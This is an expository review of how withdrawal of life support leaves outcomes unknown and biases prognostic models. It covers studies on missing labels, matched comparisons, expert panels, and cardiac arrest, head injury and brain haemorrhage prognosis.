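The same difficulty arises wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes a researcher can see. For example, judges release some defendants before trial and jail others, and only those released can miss their court date. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem* and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them can be a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone.

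De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use coma as one of their examples. Let $Y$ be recovery under continued treatment, $X$ the information in the patient's record, and $D = 1$ a decision to continue. Doctors want to know $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$. A model trained only on patients who stayed on life support estimates

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$$

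which is the chance of recovery among patients whom doctors had already judged worth treating.

Standard statistical corrections can close the gap between these two quantities only if every kind of patient has some chance of continued treatment, a requirement called positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this requirement will often fail when people select the cases by predicting the same outcome as the model. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so no amount of past data will show how they would have behaved if released. Similarly, if doctors always withdraw life support from intensive care patients with a particular combination of test results, a model has no examples of what happens when such patients continue treatment. It will still produce a prediction for them by extrapolating from other patients, who may be quite different.

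The corrections also require the data to contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may withdraw life support because of a bedside observation that never enters the database. The patients who remain on treatment will then have better chances than their records suggest. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes both the predictions and the tests of their accuracy misleading.

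De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to fill part of the gap with experts' judgement. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the researcher uses that decision as the label. They tried this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which reports to investigate. The model predicted whether the authorities would place the child outside the home within two years, but the researchers knew this outcome only for investigated reports. For reports with less than a 5% chance of investigation, they assumed no placement would have followed.

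On the real calls, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because few reports were so clearly unlikely to be investigated. The researchers then altered the data so that staff had dismissed many more reports and were right every time. A model trained only on the investigated reports did badly on some of the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated reports alone did not reveal this.

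This remedy depends on the experts being right where they agree. In the altered data they were right by design. In intensive care, doctors may agree that a certain kind of patient never recovers because they have never seen one recover, and that may be because they always withdraw life support from such patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can come from shared misconceptions but leave that case to future work.

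### Ten ways to fill in a missing outcome

A researcher building a model has to decide how to handle patients whose care was withdrawn, even if the decision is to leave them out. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "label indeterminacy" for cases where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in. This differs from ordinary missing data, such as a laboratory result that someone may still find.

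To see how much the choice matters, they trained ten random forests on their data from one American hospital, where 1,650 of 2,676 comatose patients had died after withdrawal. The models differed only in how they handled the withdrawn patients. Six used estimates from a panel of experts who had reviewed these patients' files and judged their chances under continued treatment. The table gives each method, its assumption, and the share of withdrawn patients for whom the resulting model predicted a 1% or lower chance of recovery, a threshold doctors often use when they discuss withdrawal.

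| What the method does with withdrawn patients | What it assumes | Share given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Their labels are missing at random | 30.1% |
| Leaves them out, and gives more weight to treated patients who resemble them | Positivity holds, and no unrecorded factor influenced the decision | 31.0% |
| Counts them all as not recovering | Every withdrawal decision was correct | 52.0% |
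| Copies the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on treatment | The measure of similarity is the right one, and a close match exists | 23.4% |
| Uses three experts' estimates as separate labels | All experts deserve equal weight, even when they conflict | 6.7% |
| Uses the average of the three estimates | An average of conflicting views is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Uses the highest of the three estimates | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
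| Uses the highest estimate if all three are above 1% or none is; otherwise leaves the patient out | Experts are right when they agree, and disputed cases have nothing to teach | 10.9% |
| Uses the estimates only if all three are 1% or less; otherwise leaves the patient out | Experts are right when they agree that there is almost no chance | 43.9% |
| Does the same, and also weights the treated patients | The same, and no unrecorded factor influenced the decision | 42.7% |

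Several of these assumptions are known to be false for this hospital. Patients whose care was withdrawn differed clinically from the others, so their labels were not missing at random. Some had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors were almost certain to withdraw care. Doctors also acted on information missing from the data, such as what relatives told them. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to assume past decisions were perfect when the model is meant to improve them, yet biomedical researchers very commonly assume that every withdrawal was correct.

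They first tested the ten models on the patients with known outcomes. They divided these patients into five groups and tested each model on each group in turn, after training it on the other four groups and any withdrawn patients its method included. The models' average AUCs ranged from 0.921 to 0.927. These differences are smaller than the variation between test groups, so a developer who followed the usual practice would have no reason to prefer any of the ten.

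The models disagreed widely about the patients whose care was withdrawn. The share with a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less, which Schoeffer and colleagues describe as no chance, ranged from 0.6% to 52% across models. For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while at least one other predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of over 70%, and the model that copied the nearest match predicted under 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

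The models ranked the withdrawn patients' chances differently, which would not happen if some models simply predicted worse outcomes than others across the board. One model placed 74 of these patients in its bottom third, while another placed them in its top third. Predictions from any two models trained differently will differ to some extent, but the predictions of these ten differed more for the withdrawn patients than for those with known outcomes.

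### Can a better method settle the matter?

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better ways of filling in missing labels do not solve the basic problem. Every method relies on an assumption that either cannot be checked or is already known to be wrong. Good performance on patients with known outcomes cannot show which method is right for patients whose outcomes are unknown.

The 19.6% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement among the more sensible methods, because it includes a patient if any two of the ten models conflict, and some of the ten are weak. The largest conflict was between the model that counted every withdrawal as correct and the one that copied the nearest match. For 202 patients, the first predicted 1% or less and the second more than 10%. The model that left withdrawn patients out and the one that averaged the experts conflicted in this way over only 2 patients.

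Even these two could lead to different decisions. The first put 30.1% of withdrawn patients at or below the 1% threshold and the second only 6.9%, so they placed at least 23% of the patients on opposite sides of it. Part of this gap may come from the choice of label. The experts picked a range, such as "above 5% and up to 10%", and the researchers used the top of the range as the label, which raised the estimates and made a prediction of 1% or less harder to reach. Using the middle of each range would have been just as defensible.

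The finding that the models performed equally well also depends on the measure, since AUC ignores calibration. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models on 2,497 patients with estimates from the same panel, and also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.25.

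One of their neural networks learned only from patients with known outcomes, while another was strongly adjusted to match the experts' estimates for the rest. On known outcomes, their AUCs were almost identical (0.882 and 0.884), but the first network had a Brier score of 0.116 and the second had one of 0.407. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

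A measure that is sensitive to calibration can distinguish models with similar AUCs, but it cannot show which of them is right about the withdrawn patients. Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 had recovered. A model can be accurate for a group like this and still greatly overestimate the chance of recovery for patients in much worse condition. The network that matched the experts did worse than a constant guess of 50% on patients with known outcomes, because it predicted a low chance of recovery for many who recovered. It would be the better model for the withdrawn patients only if the experts were right about them.

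A better method works in some circumstances. In a simulation, Healy and colleagues gave more weight to treated patients who resembled those whose care was withdrawn. When recorded characteristics explained the withdrawals, the estimate was 27.6%, almost exactly the true 27.5%. When an unrecorded characteristic also played a part, the estimate was 28.2%, still close. But every simulated patient had some chance of continued treatment, and the unrecorded characteristic affected recovery no more than any of the recorded ones did. The researchers were also estimating a single average for the whole group, whereas a bedside model has to be right about each kind of patient, including those whom doctors almost never keep on life support.

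*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that if the decision-maker had information that the data lack, the data can narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single answer, a researcher has to assume that the recorded information fully accounts for whose label is missing, and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. In the example of the 100 patients, if we assume only that those whose care was withdrawn would have done no better than those who continued, the recovery rate must be between 5% and 25%. No method of filling in the missing labels can narrow that range without another assumption.

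The conclusion therefore holds for a fixed set of records, but it would be too strong as a claim about what anyone can ever learn. As Schoeffer and colleagues themselves note, a prognostic model has to estimate how often future patients of the same kind recover with treatment. This does not require finding out what would have happened to a particular patient who died, which is impossible. More sophisticated calculations on the old data would not help with the estimate, but data from hospitals that continue treatment for such patients would, and so would better records of why doctors withdrew it.

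Schoeffer and colleagues propose predicting something other than recovery. A program could show doctors how experts had judged similar patients, or whether those experts had agreed, and neither involves an unknowable label. This would be more honest than giving a single probability of recovery, but the family would still want to know whether the experts were right, and the program could not show that. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers who do predict recovery report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method, which of its assumptions they checked, and which choices were arbitrary.

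### Finding the withdrawals

All ten methods require the researcher to know which patients died after withdrawal, but hospital databases often do not make this clear. Standard diagnosis codes record neurological outcomes incompletely, and reading every patient's notes takes too long in a study of many thousands of people.

Clive, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, tried to automate the search for withdrawals in patient records. They read the discharge summaries of 3,000 patients from two Boston hospital systems and found 938 who had been comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 444 (47.3%) died after withdrawal of life support. They then trained a random forest to recognize the withdrawals from diagnosis codes and words in the summaries. On unseen patients from the same two systems, it found 212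 of 219 withdrawals and wrongly flagged 13 other patients, with an AUC of 0.992.

Clive and colleagues got much worse results when they trained the model in one hospital system and tested it in the other. A model trained on 94 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found only 31 of 181 withdrawals at Mass General Brigham. A model trained on 366 patients from Mass General Brigham found 23 of 38 at Beth Israel Deaconess. They attribute the failures to the small number of training cases and to differences in how staff at the two systems write notes.

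The model that missed 150 of 181 withdrawals still had an AUC of 0.903. It usually gave higher scores to patients with a withdrawal than to those without, but the cutoff chosen at the first hospital was far too high for the second. A new cutoff might catch many of the withdrawals it missed, but someone would have to read a sample of notes at every new hospital to set one.

Errors of this kind would defeat the purpose of several methods in the table. If researchers try to exclude patients whose care was withdrawn but fail to identify most of them, they will count the missed patients as ordinary deaths. The model will then learn from those withdrawals, while its developers believe they have removed them.

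The timing of the decision is also hard to recover. Clive and colleagues had to use the time from admission to death instead. Of the 444 patients, 189 (42.6%) died within three days of admission, so at least that share of the decisions also came within three days. But a researcher would need the actual time of the decision to know which test results the doctors had seen when they made it.

Identifying a withdrawal of care does not explain why it happened. The words that most helped the model identify withdrawals described the act and its result, such as "expired" and the abbreviation for "comfort measures only". Phrases about the reason, such as "poor prognosis", were less useful. The model may therefore be unable to distinguish a death that followed a pessimistic forecast from one that followed a patient's firm refusal of treatment, although only the first could be a self-fulfilling prognosis.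 The method also needs detailed notes. Clive and colleagues used only summaries of more than 500 words, which excluded 80% of the notes.

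## Recovery that withdrawal may have prevented after cardiac arrest and head injury

Several studies estimate how patients who died after withdrawal of life support would have fared with more treatment. Some base the estimate on similar patients who stayed on life support. Others use patients from countries where doctors rarely withdraw it, or ask experts to judge from the patients' files what would have happened.

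### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Matching is possible because doctors and families do not always make the same decision for similar patients. Researchers use a model to estimate each patient's probability of withdrawal, called the propensity score, from recorded characteristics such as age and the severity of the injury. They then pair each patient who died after withdrawal with a similar-scoring patient who continued treatment, and use the second patient's outcome as an estimate of what would have happened to the first with continued treatment. If 20 of 100 matched patients who continued treatment recover, the researchers estimate that about 20 of the 100 who died would have recovered.

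The accuracy of the estimate depends on why the partner stayed on life support. If her family objected to withdrawal on religious grounds, she is a good substitute, because their beliefs are unrelated to her injury. But if she stayed on it because of a hopeful sign missing from the database, her chances were better than her score indicates. A study with many such pairs will overestimate how many patients would have recovered with continued care.

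Matching cannot produce an estimate for patients who have no match. These are usually the worst injured, for whom doctors almost never continue treatment, so the positivity assumption fails.

Comparing countries reduces the problem of unrecorded hopeful signs. In South Korea and some Italian communities, doctors rarely or never withdraw life support, so patients continue treatment because of where they live, whatever their doctors think of their chances. However, hospitals there may also differ in the patients they admit and the care they give. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat a patient less intensively even where they cannot withdraw life support, which would make the estimate of recovery too low.

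Experts can judge any patient, including those without a match, but they trained in hospitals where most pessimistic forecasts went uncorrected.

### The European criteria for a poor prognosis

The earlier matched studies of cardiac arrest, led by Jonathan Elmer in 2016 and Teresa May in 2019, examined withdrawal in the first 72 hours. In both, patients whose treatment was withdrawn that early were less likely to survive with a good outcome than matched patients who continued treatment. Guidelines already advised against such early decisions, so these studies left open whether withdrawal is safe when doctors wait and test properly.

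The European Resuscitation Council (ERC) and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) set out in 2021 what proper testing means. Doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the arrest. If the patient is still unconscious and makes at most an abnormal reflex movement in response to pain, they look for six signs:

- Neither the pupils nor the corneas react.
- Stimulating a nerve in each arm produces no response in the brain's cortex.
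- The EEG shows one of several patterns classed as highly malignant.
- The blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release.
- The patient had continuous muscle jerks in the first 72 hours.
- A brain scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

A poor outcome is likely if the patient has at least two of these signs. With one or none, the prognosis is indeterminate, and the guidelines recommend that doctors keep observing the patient and test again.

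Two tests are required because a single one can mislead. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) covers 127 patients in Berlin who had an EEG 5 to 14 days after the arrest and had been off continuous sedation for at least a day. Eighteen had an almost flat EEG without abnormal discharges. Seventeen of them died or left intensive care unconscious, but the other, a 67-year-old woman, regained consciousness. Of 24 patients with a very high level of neuron-specific enolase, one left intensive care with no more than minor deficits.

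Some trials now write the waiting period into their protocols. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* is the protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest. It has a doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received make the prognosis after 72 hours. Before then, doctors may not withdraw life support on the grounds that they expect a poor outcome.

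### Withdrawal under and outside the criteria

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, combined matching with a comparison of countries. They studied 497 patients from two international trials of temperature control, TTM and TTM2, whose doctors had withdrawn life support at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. Almost all died. They excluded withdrawals in the first 72 hours. Both trials required full intensive care, with few exceptions, until a formal assessment on the fourth or fifth day. The median time of withdrawal was 143 hours, almost twice the 76 hours at Elmer and colleagues' centre.

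The controls were 975 patients from a Korean registry and 245 from an Italian study, none of whom had life support withdrawn. Lagebrant and colleagues paired patients with similar estimated probabilities of withdrawal, based on characteristics such as age, the cause of the arrest, the first heart rhythm and the time until circulation returned. Very different patients can have similar probabilities, since several mild risk factors can add up to as much as one grave one, so the researchers also required both patients in a pair to have the same number of unfavourable ERC/ESICM signs. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

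| Patients compared | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome with continued treatment | Survival with a poor outcome after withdrawal | Survival with a poor outcome with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| All matched patients, Korean controls | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 4 of 297 | 41 of 298 (14%) |
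| All matched patients, Italian controls | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 2 of 165 | 37 of 166 (22%) |

Of the 497 patients, 303 (61%) had at least two signs. None of their matched controls recovered to independence, and neither did any unmatched controls with two or more signs. These controls were 413 Korean and Italian patients in total. With no recoveries among 413 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate extends to about 0.9%, so Lagebrant and colleagues have good grounds for calling the risk of a false pessimistic prediction negligible in this group.

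This also helps with missing labels. If a patient had two or more of these signs and died after withdrawal, a developer can cite evidence from patients who continued treatment to defend counting the death as a "poor outcome".

Labelling these deaths as ones that would have happened anyway is harder to defend. After adjusting the controls to resemble the 303 patients, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 69 of them (23%) would have survived with severe disability. These patients were in Clara's position, because the forecast of a poor outcome was right and withdrawal still changed the outcome from disability to death. A model trained on such records to predict death will therefore be too pessimistic even if every forecast of a "poor outcome" was correct. Lagebrant and colleagues count preventing survival with severe disability as a benefit of withdrawal, but it is a benefit only for patients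 who would not have wanted to live that way.

### The patients with an indeterminate prognosis

Nearly two in five of the 497 patients had fewer than two recorded signs. Their doctors did not necessarily break any rule, because they were following the trials' own protocols and the researchers applied the 2021 criteria afterwards. But the patients who would have recovered with continued care are likely to be in this group.

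The paper's abstract gives misleading figures for patients with an indeterminate prognosis. It reports a good outcome in one of them (0.3%), against 18 to 26% of matched controls. The full results show that these percentages cover all matched patients, about half of whom had two or more signs. The estimate that "up to 18%" of patients with an indeterminate prognosis might have recovered has the same problem, because it comes from adjusted figures of 88 of 496 and 85 of 497, which also include all matched patients.

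The rate for indeterminate patients alone must be higher, since no patient with at least two signs recovered. Of the 298 matched Korean controls, 150 had at least two signs, so all 55 good outcomes came from the other 148, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian controls gives 43 of 94, or 46%. The 148 and the 94 both include some patients who had fewer than two of the tests and might have met the criteria if they had been tested more fully.

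The figure of 37 to 46% is probably too high an estimate of how many of the indeterminate patients who died would have recovered, perhaps by a lot. The researchers did not match on whether the control was still in a coma when doctors withdrew life support from the other patient. Half of the withdrawals came after 143 hours, when the patients had gone about six days without waking. A control who woke on day four and recovered could still be matched to one of them.

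The matched pairs also underrepresent the patients whom doctors thought worst off. Only 60% of the patients who died after withdrawal had a Korean match, and 33% had an Italian match. Among the Korean controls with a probability of withdrawal above 60%, 3 of 73 had a good outcome, compared with 52 of 225 of the rest. In the Italian group, the corresponding figures were 11 of 80 and 32 of 86. So the doctors judged prognosis much better than chance, and most of the recoveries apparently lost were among patients whose care they might have either continued or withdrawn.

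These losses also occurred when doctors waited longer. When doctors withdrew life support before the median of 143 hours, 71% of patients had two or more signs, compared with 54% when they withdrew it later. Of the controls for the early group, 10 to 15% reached a good outcome, compared with 23 to 30% of those for the late group. Doctors seem to have withdrawn life support sooner in clear cases and later in doubtful ones, and they might have treated some of the doubtful cases for longer still.

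A broader comparison is less alarming. Lagebrant and colleagues also matched all eligible patients in the trials with those in Korea and Italy, whether or not care had been withdrawn. The share with a good outcome was 31 to 32% in every group, but the share who survived with a poor outcome was 4% in the trials and 10 to 12% in the Korean and Italian data.

This result does not rule out preventable deaths. If withdrawal prevented good outcomes in 88 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, it lowered the overall rate of such outcomes by about 3 percentage points. Differences in care or in patients between the studies could easily hide an effect of that size. The trials mostly enrolled patients whose arrest had a cardiac cause, while the Korean and Italian studies included arrests from any cause, and matching only partly corrects for this.

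### What 38 experts thought

Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists in care after cardiac arrest to assess, one by one, the 1,431 patients with uncertain outcomes. Three or four experts at a time met by video for an hour, looked at the original scans and EEGs, and could question a presenter who had the full record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%. Other researchers later used these estimates as training labels.

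The researchers focused on a 1% chance because clinicians in an earlier survey had considered it important. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (63.8%), and all the experts did in 227 (15.9%).

| Chance of recovery | All experts estimated less | Experts disagreed | All experts estimated at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
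| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% is the share of patients for whom at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. The median estimate was below 1%, so the figure does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered, or even that most experts thought they might. Requiring only one such expert is also a lenient test, because each additional reviewer makes it easier to pass. If three experts each had a 30% chance of answering "at least 1%", independently of one another, about 66% of cases would pass.

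But the three real experts all agreed on a chance of at least 1% in 15.9% of cases, whereas the imaginary panel would do so in fewer than 3%, so the experts were evidently recognizing something in those files. Lagebrant and colleagues say the experts agreed on a chance above 1% in a third of cases, which is about twice the actual figure.

The 1,431 deaths include the 564 from organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, and many of these patients may have died despite everything the hospital could do. But the paper's summary describes all 1,431 as having died after withdrawal.

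The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts from the treating hospital gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they knew the hospital's patients better or shared the habits of the colleagues who made the decisions.

Elmer and colleagues checked the estimates in two ways. They showed the same experts 34 of the cases again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, concealing the outcome. Every estimate for these patients was above 25%, and the median was above 50%. So the experts could recognize a good outcome, but they saw these patients' records up to discharge, which made the task much easier. Nobody could check whether patients given a 5% chance of recovery would recover 5% of the time.

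The panel's disagreement is still useful evidence that a family told "no chance of recovery" by one specialist might have been told "a small chance" by another with the same file. No one can tell from the records alone who was right, so Elmer and colleagues calculate that the share of all 2,391 patients with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone with an uncertain outcome would have done badly, to 86%, if all of them would have done well. The experts' answers make the upper end of that range very implausible.

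### How long patients take to wake

Whether early withdrawal of care prevents recoveries depends partly on when patients wake. At Elmer and colleagues' centre, patients who recovered consciousness did so a median of 47 hours after the arrest, but a quarter of them took more than 91 hours. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours, and a quarter within 37 hours.

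These waking times are probably too short, because a patient who would have woken on day six but died after withdrawal on day three is not counted as a late waker. If doctors conclude from the records that patients who wake usually do so early, and withdraw life support from those who have not woken by then, the next set of records will support that conclusion even more strongly.

Patients who wake late usually recover less fully. In a single-centre study by Rey and colleagues (2019), summarized by Sharma, they more often had an unfavourable outcome, both just after waking and three months later. Sedation can also delay waking without any further brain damage, particularly when doctors must keep a patient deeply sedated to stop prolonged seizures.

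Some hospitals have continued treating patients with poor test results and then followed them for years. Petzinka, Endisch and colleagues (2018), in *Unresponsive wakefulness or coma after cardiac arrest*, identified 89 such patients in Berlin who were in a coma or in unresponsive wakefulness (a newer name for the vegetative state) when they left intensive care, after a median stay of 27 days. The researchers could trace 63 of them, and only 2 had improved beyond unresponsive wakefulness.

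Doerrfuss and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital, say that its long-term follow-up found "no case of an unexpected late recovery". They take this as a sign that their method of prognosis, which normally includes at least seven days of observation, carries a low risk of self-fulfilment. The two accounts are compatible if tests had not ruled out recovery in the patients who improved, or if the improvement was slight.

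This is evidence against the idea that many patients would wake if doctors waited for months. It is less relevant to withdrawal on day three or six, because the Berlin patients had already failed to wake during several weeks of intensive care, and anyone who woke in the second week had left the group before the follow-up began. The researchers also lost track of 26 patients.

The Berlin results also show that a patient can lack a clear sign of severe damage on a given test and still never regain consciousness. Each of four tests (the nerve response, the EEG, a brain scan and neuron-specific enolase) was severely abnormal in only 22 to 49% of the tested patients who never improved. An indeterminate prognosis means that the doctors do not know what will happen, and some of these patients will have no better prospects than those who meet the criteria.

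### Matched patients after head injury

Head injury has no equivalent of the two-sign rule, and recovery takes longer. UCSF's *Long-Term Prognosis for Some Patients With Severe Brain Injury Better Than Expected* (2021) describes a follow-up of 484 patients with moderate or severe injuries. Within 12 months, one in four of those in a vegetative state knew who they were, where they were and the date. Because the study followed patients with known outcomes, it shows that such recoveries happen but not how often withdrawal prevents them.

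Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, addressed this with data from TRACK-TBI, a study of head-injured patients at 18 American trauma centres. The analysis covered 1,392 patients in intensive care, 90 of whom died after treatment was withdrawn. Comparing these 90 directly with the others would have been worthless because the two groups were so different. The withdrawal group was 59 years old on average and the others 42.5, according to Healy and colleagues. The withdrawal group also had much weaker movement responses on arrival, and 44% had needed part of the skull removed to relieve pressure, compared with 14% of the others.

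The researchers therefore estimated each patient's probability of withdrawal and found comparable patients for 80 of the 90. To improve the matching, they divided the patients who had continued treatment into three tiers, with probabilities of up to 11%, 11 to 27% and 27 to 70%. They knew the six-month outcome of 56 matched patients who had continued treatment, 31 (55%) of whom had died.

More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence (a score of 4 or more on the extended Glasgow Outcome Scale). The announcement from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), puts the figure at more than 40%, and Smithsonian magazine reported 42% within 12 months. It adds that many patients who died after withdrawal would probably have died anyway.

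These percentages all exclude patients who died. Among the 25 survivors, 30 to 40% is about 8 to 10 people, or 14 to 18% of all 56 patients. The share of all patients is more relevant to a family deciding about withdrawal, because they do not yet know whether the patient will survive. With so few patients, chance alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 30%.

Recovery depended heavily on the tier. At least half of the survivors in the two lower tiers were partly independent by six months. Nobody in the highest tier had reached that level by then, but two people had by 12 months. They could live independently, with some limits on work, leisure or relationships. A study that stopped at six months would have recorded both as poor outcomes. Very few of the matched patients remained in a vegetative state at six months, although fear of that outcome is a common reason to withdraw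 care early.

The result may still overestimate the chance of recovery. Healy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the TRACK-TBI analysis, list unrecorded factors that influence the decision to withdraw treatment, including clinical details, the habits of doctors and hospitals, and personal beliefs. The clinical details are the main worry, because patients who continued treatment may have differed in ways that gave them better chances than the patients they were matched with.

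### Recovery up to two years later

Shawn Eagle, a neurosurgery researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues extended the follow-up to 24 months in a study published in January 2026. Troy (2026), in *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury*, reports that they used records of more than 500 patients with severe head injuries at one Pittsburgh hospital between 2002 and 2018. Like Sanders, they matched patients who died after withdrawal with others who had similar injuries and characteristics but continued treatment.

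About 38% of the patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury had regained partial independence by two years, meaning they could spend at least eight hours a day without help. About 25% went from no independence to partial independence between six months and two years, and 13% did so in the second year alone. Eagle and his colleagues also found that late deterioration was uncommon.

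The 38% applies only to patients who were still alive and fully dependent at three months. It does not establish what UPMC, the medical centre affiliated with the university, concludes in its announcement, which is that more than one in three critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if doctors had not withdrawn life support. Patients who died before three months would lower the share for the whole group, and patients who had already regained some independence would raise it. The researchers note that even among survivors, recovery to partial independence "still represents a minority".

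The finding about timing is stronger because it does not depend on the matching, and the patients did improve in the second year. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) quotes Eagle as saying that patients who go on to recover well often do not follow commands until about two weeks after the injury, while many withdrawals happen in the first three days. A patient who would recover well may therefore look the same on the third day as one who will never wake.

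Eagle and his colleagues also examined IMPACT, a prognostic model that estimates the risk of death or severe disability from information available soon after a head injury, such as age, consciousness, pupil reactions and a brain scan. Some patients with a high predicted risk later became independent. That alone does not make the model wrong, since one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 90% should survive without severe disability. The model's developers intended it for designing clinical trials, and Eagle considers it too imprecise for deciding which patients have a chance of recovery.

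The Pittsburgh and TRACK-TBI results agree, but they are not fully independent, because Pittsburgh took part in TRACK-TBI and some patients may appear in both. The Pittsburgh results also come from a single hospital over 16 years, so they may partly reflect its surgeons and rehabilitation services.

### A centre with no missed recoveries

The most favourable evidence for pessimistic forecasts in a mixed group of brain injuries comes from a Paris study, *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024). It followed 349 patients, most of whom other hospitals had referred to a specialist unit. Lack of oxygen had caused 36% of the injuries and trauma 19%. A team of specialists examined each patient for about a week with behavioural tests, EEGs and brain scans, then classified the prognosis as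 good, uncertain or poor.

After a year, 33% of the patients with a good prognosis had regained at least partial independence, compared with 20% of those with an uncertain prognosis and none of those with a poor one. Treating doctors had withdrawn life support from about 61% of the poor-prognosis group, so the evidence about continued treatment in that group comes from a few dozen patients at most. The researchers also kept patients in the analysis when doctors had only agreed not to add new treatments, and some of them might have lived longer with full care.

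Excluding patients whose care was withdrawn made the team's forecasts look less accurate. For patients assessed with at least six kinds of test, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 73.5%, and for those with fewer tests it fell from 66.1% to 50%. Most of the excluded patients had a poor prognosis, the category in which the team made no known mistakes, so accuracy would have fallen even if all of those forecasts were right. The fall could also mean that withdrawal had made some wrong forecasts appear correct. In both analyses, forecasts based on more kinds of test were less often uncertain and more often accurate.

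The team saw its patients a median of 33 days after injury, so most patients who wake early would never have reached the unit, and the specialists had weeks of observation to draw on. Their success supports pessimistic forecasts based on long observation and many tests, but it does not justify the same confidence on day three, when doctors make many of their decisions after a head injury.

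## Early limits on care and the scores for brain haemorrhage

Bleeding into the brain tissue accounts for only 10 to 15% of strokes, but it is the deadliest kind. *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* gives death rates ranging from 35% at one week to 59% at one year, with half of the deaths in the first 48 hours. Doctors and families often decide about life support within a day, when they know little beyond the patient's condition on arrival and the results of the first brain scan. The ICH score is the best-known way to estimate the risk of death from that information.

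### How the ICH score works

J. Claude Hemphill and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published the score in *The ICH score* (2001). They reviewed the records of patients from 1997 and 1998 and used logistic regression to find what predicted death within 30 days. The group contained 152 patients, of whom 45% died, according to QxMD's *ICH Score*, an online calculator. Five features earn points:

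| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 3–4: 2 points; 5–12: 1 point; 13–15: none |
| Volume of the bleed | 30 cm³ or more: 1 point |
| Blood in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers | 1 point |
| Bleed that began in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 point |
| Age | 80 or over: 1 point |

Sembill, Gerner and colleagues (2017), in *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients*, list the death rate for each total among the original patients:

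| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 0% | 13% | 26% | 72% | 97% | 100% |

For example, a 60-year-old man might arrive in a deep coma, with 4 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 40 cm³ bleed near the surface of the brain, and blood in the ventricles. He gets 2 points for the coma, 1 for the volume of the bleed and 1 for the blood in the ventricles, for a total of 4. Of the original patients with that total, 97% died.

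These rates are less certain than they look. Only six of the original patients scored 5, and although all six died, the true death rate for such patients could be as low as about 54%. Nobody scored 6. The same total can also cover very different patients. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Witsch, Siegerink and colleagues, 2021) points out that an 81-year-old with a 5 ml bleed and a 25-year-old with a 35 ml bleed both get 1 point.

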